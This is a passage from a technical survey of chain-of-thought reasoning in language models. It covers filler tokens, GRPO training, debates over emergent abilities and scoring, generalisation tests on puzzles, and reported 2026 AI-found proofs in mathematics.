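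The small transformer learned to use the dots only because its training data also contained chains that wrote out the pairwise sums in a fixed order. It did not learn this from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning. LaMDA may therefore have failed with dots in 2022 either because the arithmetic needed real intermediate results or because the model had not learned to use the extra positions.

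Some newer models can use filler without training designed for it. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted filler between a question and its answer, and included five examples in the same format. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, both large open models. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

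Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, so the content of the filler mattered little. The researchers could also read intermediate values, such as the atomic numbers, from the model's internal state at the filler positions. A longer answer can therefore improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. To test whether a written explanation helps, researchers need to compare it with filler of the same length as well as with a direct answer.

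### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Written steps can also help with problems short enough for one pass. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces this benefit to the training data. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe that climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital is more likely to answer correctly if it first writes "Paris", because it can then use two connections that are common in its training text.

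In general, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, but its training data rarely contain the two together. If an intermediate variable B accounts for the whole connection between them, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

In an invented example, a model's training texts link newborn babies with poor sleep and poor sleep with drinking a lot of coffee, but never babies with coffee. Suppose 80% of new parents sleep badly, and 70% of bad sleepers and 30% of good sleepers drink a lot of coffee. The correct probability that a new parent drinks a lot of coffee is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If 40% of the population drink a lot of coffee, a model that answers directly will probably give a figure close to 40%, because it has learned no link between babies and coffee.

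A model that writes the intermediate step first will write "sleeps badly" in about 80% of its chains and then predict 70%. In the other chains it will predict 30%. The average over many chains is the correct 62%, which no single chain gives, and this is another reason to sample more than one.

Prystawski and colleagues studied variables arranged in a line, with training data that contain only neighbouring pairs. They proved that, under their assumptions about how the model learns, going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly.

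They then trained small transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed variables close together in the network, and certain pairs never appeared in the same sample. For those pairs, the models predicted one variable from the other much better when they first generated values for other variables, and they could choose useful ones themselves. Generating values for irrelevant variables didn't help. For strongly related pairs that did appear together in training, direct prediction was almost perfect.

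The benefit disappeared when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the models learned no reliable links to connect. The team also deliberately chose pairs with strong connections, because the overall average would have been a good enough guess for weakly connected pairs.

This account seems more relevant to preferences than the one about fixed depth. Few texts connect one person's mix of purchases with the next product they will want, but many connect purchases with hobbies, and hobbies with products. A model could connect the purchases to the product by writing down the hobby. However, the formula works only if the intermediate step accounts for the whole connection between the starting fact and the prediction. If new parents also drink more coffee because they meet other parents in cafés, a prediction of their coffee drinking based only on sleep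 will be too low.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers teach reasoning models which steps to write mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes in detail one such method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

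The model first writes several chains for the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the chain a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the probability of the chains that did better than the group's average and lowers the probability of the others, with a limit on how far one update can change the model. For *G* chains with rewards *r*₁ to *r_G*, the advantage of chain *i* is

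$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four chains and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct chain has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong chain has one of about −0.6. The update makes every token of the correct chain more likely, including any faulty or useless steps in it, because the reward depends only on the answer.

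If all four chains are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and the chains grew much longer during training. The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable chains before the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1.

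### Does the training create new ability?

An increase from 15.6% to 70% could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Training can make a model more reliable but narrow the range of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

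Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Fine-tuning on chains from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems they could solve.

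Another result from 2025 supports the same conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which contain no information about the correct answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. The training must have brought out something the model could already do. Models from other families often gained little or nothing from such rewards, so the result may depend on how Qwen's developers pretrained it.

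One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts at an AIME problem may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its chain correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME even with many attempts.

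The length and variety of training may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

These findings are compatible. GRPO has to start from solutions the model finds at least occasionally, but each update changes which solutions it finds next. Over a long run, it could reach solutions the original model would almost never have produced. Short runs on one kind of problem may end before that happens. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, so it remains unclear how much new ability longer training gives a larger one. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, also warns that apparent gains in reasoning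 may come from the prompt, the answer checker or the structure of a benchmark.

Models still need the chain of thought after reinforcement learning. He et al. used GRPO and two similar methods to train small models to combine 32 rearrangements. After training, the models were 71% to 80% accurate when they could use their chains, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers replaced the chains with filler.

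## Whether reasoning appears suddenly as models grow

In the 2022 experiments, chain-of-thought prompting greatly helped the largest models but did nothing for the smallest. Several of the same researchers soon presented this as one case of a wider pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of tasks and techniques that seemed to work only above a certain scale. Other researchers have disputed how sudden these changes are, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the point as contested.

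### The 2022 definition

An ability is emergent, by the 2022 definition, if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, accuracy stays close to the level of guessing up to some point and then rises well above that level. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. For three-digit addition, a typical case, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

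Wei, Tay and colleagues extended the definition to prompting methods, counting a method as emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. For chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems, they put the threshold at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute, which corresponds to the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. For the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, it was the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. For the instruction to think step by step, without examples, it was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Each threshold is the size of a model that was tested, so the benefit could have begun anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested.

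The researchers expected better training data, model designs and methods to lower these thresholds. For example, on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Their list also includes a case in which LaMDA was fine-tuned to write out its working for eight-digit addition. The steps began to help at 40 million parameters, about 1,700 times fewer than for math word problems. The size at which written steps start to help therefore depends heavily on the task and on whether the model learns to write them from training or from a prompt.

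### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

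$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^{L} \qquad\quad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the model goes from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them, but the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2 to 0.1. A still smaller model that got half its tokens right would have an exact-match score of about 0.001. It would probably solve none of the problems on a 100-problem test, and its owners might conclude that it had no ability at all. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, but they found that assuming independence reproduces the general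 shape of the published charts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The improvement was gradual when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest models got exact matches more often than chance. OpenAI offered these models in only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, a gap wide enough that even a gradual rise can look like a jump.

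The researchers also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them were based on one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, although BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. When the team rescored several of LaMDA's apparent jumps with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

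Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the team gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

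None of these tests used chain-of-thought prompting, but the argument extends to it because one wrong step can spoil the final answer. In an invented example, direct prompting solves 5% of a set of five-step problems at every model size, and each written step is right with probability *q*. If a small model has *q* = 0.5, its chains succeed 0.5⁵ = 3% of the time, slightly less often than direct prompting. At *q* = 0.7 they succeed 17% of the time, and at *q* = 0.9, 59%. Chain-of-thought prompting would then look useless in small models and powerful in large ones, even though each step became steadily more reliable. The example doesn't prove that this happened in 2022, but it does mean that the 2022 charts are not enough to establish a sudden change in the models.

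### Objections to the scoring argument

Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They agreed that scoring only the final answer can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens. One such task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, while PaLM succeeded with 540 billion parameters.

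Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice accuracy also has a cutoff. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 36% while that of its closest rival falls from 35% to 32%, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. The 2022 paper itself contains evidence of such hidden progress on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. Small models were already giving the correct answers higher probability while their accuracy stayed near chance. The paper adds that this does not explain why accuracy jumped, or let anyone predict the scale at which it would.

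Berti and colleagues question whether token edit distance is a sensible way to grade arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results with extra test problems on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look less dramatic than it is. The meta-analysis also used a strict numerical test for emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5 on that test, and the survey gives the threshold as 100.

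These criticisms are fair, but they do not restore the original claim. Large models did improve enormously at producing correct sums, and that is the right measure for someone who needs correct sums. Checking whether a small model is making progress requires a score that gives partial credit, even if the partial answers are useless. Berti and colleagues also list four tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which performance jumped under scores with partial credit. The translation example is weaker than it looks, because BLEU, a common translation score, rewards matching runs of several words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU dropped sharply after a small increase in the error rate per token.

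Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, looked for jumps across many more models. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores changed gradually with size, and on some benchmarks the largest models did worse. However, the models also differ in their training data and methods. If each model family had a sharp threshold at a different size, pooling the families would produce a gradual curve.

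### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Parameter count may be the wrong thing to plot. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

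The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and tested them throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. On all twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss had roughly the same score, regardless of size. On eight of these benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The GSM8K tests used chain-of-thought prompts, so their results are fairly direct evidence of a threshold for written reasoning.

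A threshold in loss produces a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants fitted to data. If an ability needs a loss below *η*, setting *L*(*N*) equal to *η* and solving for *N* gives the smallest model that can have it:

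$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More or better training data lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This would explain why the 62-billion-parameter PaLM could do tasks that larger models could not.

Du and colleagues also tested the objection about scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but they showed that such a fall can be meaningless. On four-option questions, a model that always puts 100% probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is much better, although neither answers more accurately than chance. On MMLU, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss had passed the threshold.

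This is good evidence that progress on some tasks starts late, but weaker evidence for a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once they started to rise. The team did not repeat the test with continuous scores on GSM8K, whose answers depend on a chain of steps. Loss values also depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so the 2.2 figure is not universal.

Loss also doesn't determine everything a model can do. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. The copies became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the one trained only on Basque soon lost most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points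 between such pairs.

### Emergence as learning from examples

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that most supposedly emergent abilities are one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from four families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memorised facts about Hinduism and one that tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning models to follow instructions makes them more useful but doesn't give them real reasoning ability.

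The result is a useful warning about what a few-shot score measures. But it is hard to reconcile with Kojima and colleagues' large gains on multi-step arithmetic, which they got by giving GPT-3 an instruction and no examples. Berti and colleagues also doubt how far the result applies to later systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which are much stronger than the models in the study. Even if the account is right, the question of scale remains open, because the account does not explain how and when models acquire in-context learning.

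### Chance differences between training runs

Most charts of emergence show one trained model at each size. Training begins from random parameter values and usually presents the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

In the main experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were bimodal. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had failed, and few were in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

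This can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at a larger size. The average score rises from 30.5% to 56%, but the most common score goes from 5% to 90%. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of getting a failure followed by a success, which would look like emergence. It could also get two failures, two successes, or a success followed by a failure.

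The results still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token of the correct answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split. There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, and the first very successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart of single runs could greatly overestimate how large a model needs to be.

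Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small pretrained Qwen models and randomly reset their final attention layer and output layer. They then retrained the models on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, 80 times for each setting. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores split into two groups across runs, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above chance. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of loss.

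The result is less convincing as evidence about reasoning because the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. The weaker group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models had not learned to answer with one of the four letters. A third experiment, in which models turned English statements into questions, comes closer to testing whether they learn a rule. Most six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100%, but a few learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored 0%.

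### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change behind such jumps. They used Pythia, a set of open language models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

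One task was to finish a repeated string of numbers. Given a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last number, the model should predict 9. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned to do this, and larger models learned it earlier on average, but some of the smallest models never did. In a given model, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. This jump cannot be an effect of pass-or-fail scoring, because probability is a continuous measure.

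The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the number to copy.

To test whether this change caused the jump, the team took the checkpoint from just before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the later checkpoint, leaving all other parameters unchanged. The earlier checkpoint then showed most of the ability. The same procedure worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The earlier model apparently had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns.

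Experiments with artificial puzzles suggest why a model can take so long to learn where to direct its attention. In one puzzle, each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits. When the subset had eight bits, a small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to find a useful pattern, which would give larger models an advantage.

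These tasks are much simpler than multi-step reasoning, because copying a number or choosing a name takes one prediction, while a GSM8K solution takes a series of them. Baherwani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters. They also found that a model learned different examples of the same task at different times. A benchmark with thousands of varied questions could therefore show smooth progress even if the model learned to answer each type of question abruptly.

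### Three different claims

People who say that reasoning emerges may mean that it appears suddenly on a chart, that nobody could have predicted it, or that large models work in a new way. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

Other researchers can reproduce the sudden rises seen on charts, but strict scoring, small test sets, wide gaps between model sizes and single training runs all make them look sharper. Some jumps remain under continuous scoring, though the best evidence for those comes from individual small models learning simple tasks. The evidence indicates that chain-of-thought prompting helps more as a model's general ability grows and can make weak models perform worse, but it does not establish a sharp threshold.

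Researchers have struggled to predict when larger models will gain an ability. After GPT-3 failed to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that its design might be to blame, but a larger model of the same general type later succeeded. Continuous scores can reveal progress earlier, and repeated runs can show how the chance of success is changing. Loss is a good guide once the threshold is known, but scores stay flat until the loss reaches it, so they can't be used to predict where it is. None of these studies predicted the model size at which written steps would begin to help. Some of the unpredictability may be permanent, since a single training run near the threshold may or may not produce the ability.

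The idea that large models reason in a new way has the least support. Berti and colleagues discuss a demanding standard for it, proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). The standard requires researchers to identify a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains its behaviour without reference to all the individual parameters. An accuracy chart, whether smooth or jagged, can never meet it. The attention patterns in Pythia are a step towards identifying such a mechanism for simple tasks.

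The closest result for reasoning is from Yang and colleagues (2025), also summarised in the survey. They studied how models with 2 to 72 billion parameters solve rule puzzles, such as telling the pattern ABA from ABB. They found attention heads that turn words into abstract symbols, others that apply the rule to the symbols, and others that turn the result back into words. GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did not have robust versions of the symbol-making heads. But GPT-2 is also much older, so the difference may reflect its training as well as its size.

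Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends emergence on philosophical grounds, arguing that a network's abilities belong to the whole system and cannot be derived from the simple arithmetic of its individual neurons. This may well be true, but it applies equally to a small network that recognises cats, so it cannot explain why written steps would help only large language models. There is little evidence on how size changes the internal states behind written reasoning, and it is mixed. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, found a large reorganisation between an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for legal questions but none for mathematics.

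### Small models since 2022

Small models can now benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, solved many more GSM8K problems when asked to think step by step. It has about an eighth as many parameters as the smallest LaMDA model that benefited in 2022.

The evidence for even smaller and newer models is less direct. In its 2025 ProRL experiments, Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve difficult problems with long chains of thought, but did not measure how well it performed without them. Anand and colleagues report that mid-sized models with specialised training data and reinforcement learning often match or beat far larger ones. This makes a fixed minimum of around 68 billion parameters even less plausible, although their finding concerns overall performance,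 not the gain from writing out steps.

A threshold in training compute has fit the evidence better than one in parameter count. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token. Du and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to the 1.3 × 10²³ reported for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. Compute is still an imperfect guide, since Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes followed the same curve when scores were plotted against loss, but not when they were plotted against compute.

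Fine-tuning can further reduce the model size required. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues (2024) in which some abilities appeared at smaller scales after fine-tuning on the task itself. This suggests that small models may be able to learn an ability but see too few examples of it in ordinary text. So if a small model gains nothing from writing out a user's preferences, it may be too small, it may have seen too little text that connects purchases with tastes, or the task may not be one where written steps help.

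## Whether the written steps are real reasoning

A chain of thought could fall short of real reasoning in two ways. The model may have learned only the kinds of steps that appeared in its training data, in which case it will fail on unfamiliar problems. Or it may have reached its answer in some other way, in which case the steps don't explain the answer, however sensible they look. Researchers test for these faults separately because a model can have one without the other.

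### Training on some puzzles and testing on others

Developers rarely publish everything a large model was trained on, so it is hard to know whether the model has seen a test problem before. Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles.

Each puzzle applies two operations to a short string of letters. One rotates every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and moving its first letter to the end gives PPLEA. The chain of thought is the string after the first operation, and the answer is the string after the second.

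When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got every chain and answer right. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth got the whole solution right in only 0.01% of cases, even though they had practised both operations. When the test included an operation that was missing from the training, the models got none right.

String length mattered just as much. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on new four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters until the result was four letters long. Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question.

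The errors suggest that the models were repeating pairs of operations from their training. One model trained on every pair except rotating twice. In the test it always did the first rotation correctly, but its final answer was almost always wrong because it copied the closest pair it knew, a rotation followed by a shift. Another model trained only on rotating and then shifting, and was tested on shifting and then rotating. It always reached the right answer despite writing the wrong intermediate string, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. When the team added a third operation for which order does matter, the model's final answers were wrong as well.

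The paper also gives a formula for how badly a model can do on new problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R*_test is the expected error on the test problems, *R̂*_train is the average error on *n* training problems, and *B* is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The formula holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It gives only an upper bound on the test error, so a large Δ allows a model to fail but doesn't mean that it will. If all the test strings have a length that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. The formula then doesn't rule out any level of error, so the argument depends on the experiments.

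It is unclear how far those experiments apply to large models. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on these puzzles. Commercial models are trained on text of widely varying lengths on almost every subject, so fewer problems are wholly unlike their training data. The team also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzles, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and found similar failures. With noise in 30% of the question, both models' scores fell from 100% to almost zero. But fine-tuning on such narrow data may itself have specialized them to one kind of string.

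Other evidence suggests that the gaps can be easy to close. In the same experiments, the models quickly learned a missing pair of operations when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. In 2022, the far more broadly trained PaLM handled many three- and four-word names after seeing only two-word examples. Writing out steps does not by itself enable a model to generalize, and a narrowly trained model can produce neat steps that it cannot adapt at all. Finding the limits of a broadly trained model requires testing that model.

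### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran such tests on the reasoning models of the time. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Adding discs makes the puzzle longer but leaves the rules the same. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began writing shorter chains, although they had room for longer ones.

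Critics objected that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write very long answers. The models had to list every move, and a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen discs. At ten tokens per move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, which was more than the models could write in one response. Alex Lawsen, who made this objection in a reply the same month, reported that models could write a short program to solve the fifteen-disc puzzle.

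All-or-nothing scoring adds to the effect, as it does for long sums, because it can make a model's accuracy seem to collapse even when its skill at each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a seven-disc tower in 88% of attempts, a ten-disc tower in 36% and a twelve-disc tower in about 2%.

A second objection was that the Apple team had included unsolvable cases of a puzzle and counted them as failures. The puzzle involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, with rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs.

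These objections undermine the results for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain all the failures. Some models already failed at around ten discs, where the solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a version of the river puzzle that has an 11-move solution. The Apple team suggested that the river puzzle is rarer on the web, so the model had probably seen fewer examples of it. If so, the models of mid-2025 still depended a good deal on how familiar a problem was. The tower results are better evidence of how reliably a model can carry out a long routine procedure than of whether it can work out what to do.

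### New proofs in 2026

The problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were unfamiliar in a much stronger sense, because nobody had a solution for a model to learn from. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving a large class of notoriously difficult problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and compared its methods to something made by aliens. She also found the paper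 too badly written to read without help from AI, and its citations often irrelevant. The proof can be checked without relying on the paper's explanation, because it comes with a version that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify line by line.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, all hold. It states that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, for *n* variables and *m* conditions, as

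$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As *n* grows, log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input". That many tokens is about as much text as a hundred novels.

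Experts had not expected this kind of progress. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at adding up long lists of numbers, and that he was a long way from having an AI system fill in the details of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years. When Anthropic models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, Aaronson called his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was joking about people who still dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021.

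These results settle one part of the dispute by showing that, on formal problems with checkable answers, language models can reach solutions well beyond anything in their training data. The models surely drew on known techniques, as human mathematicians do, so if that makes the models' work pattern matching, the same is true of human mathematics.

The results do not show that the models reason reliably. Fortnow notes that AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. That rate is still extremely valuable in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject the failures. Most everyday inferences have no comparable check. If a model writes that a customer bought a tent because she has taken up hiking, when it was for her son's school trip, no program can detect the error. The proofs therefore do not show how well the same models reason when nothing catches a plausible mistake. Anand and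 colleagues reach a similar view from their survey, describing reasoning as a family of behaviours that depend on the task, the training and the support around the model.

### Pattern matching in people

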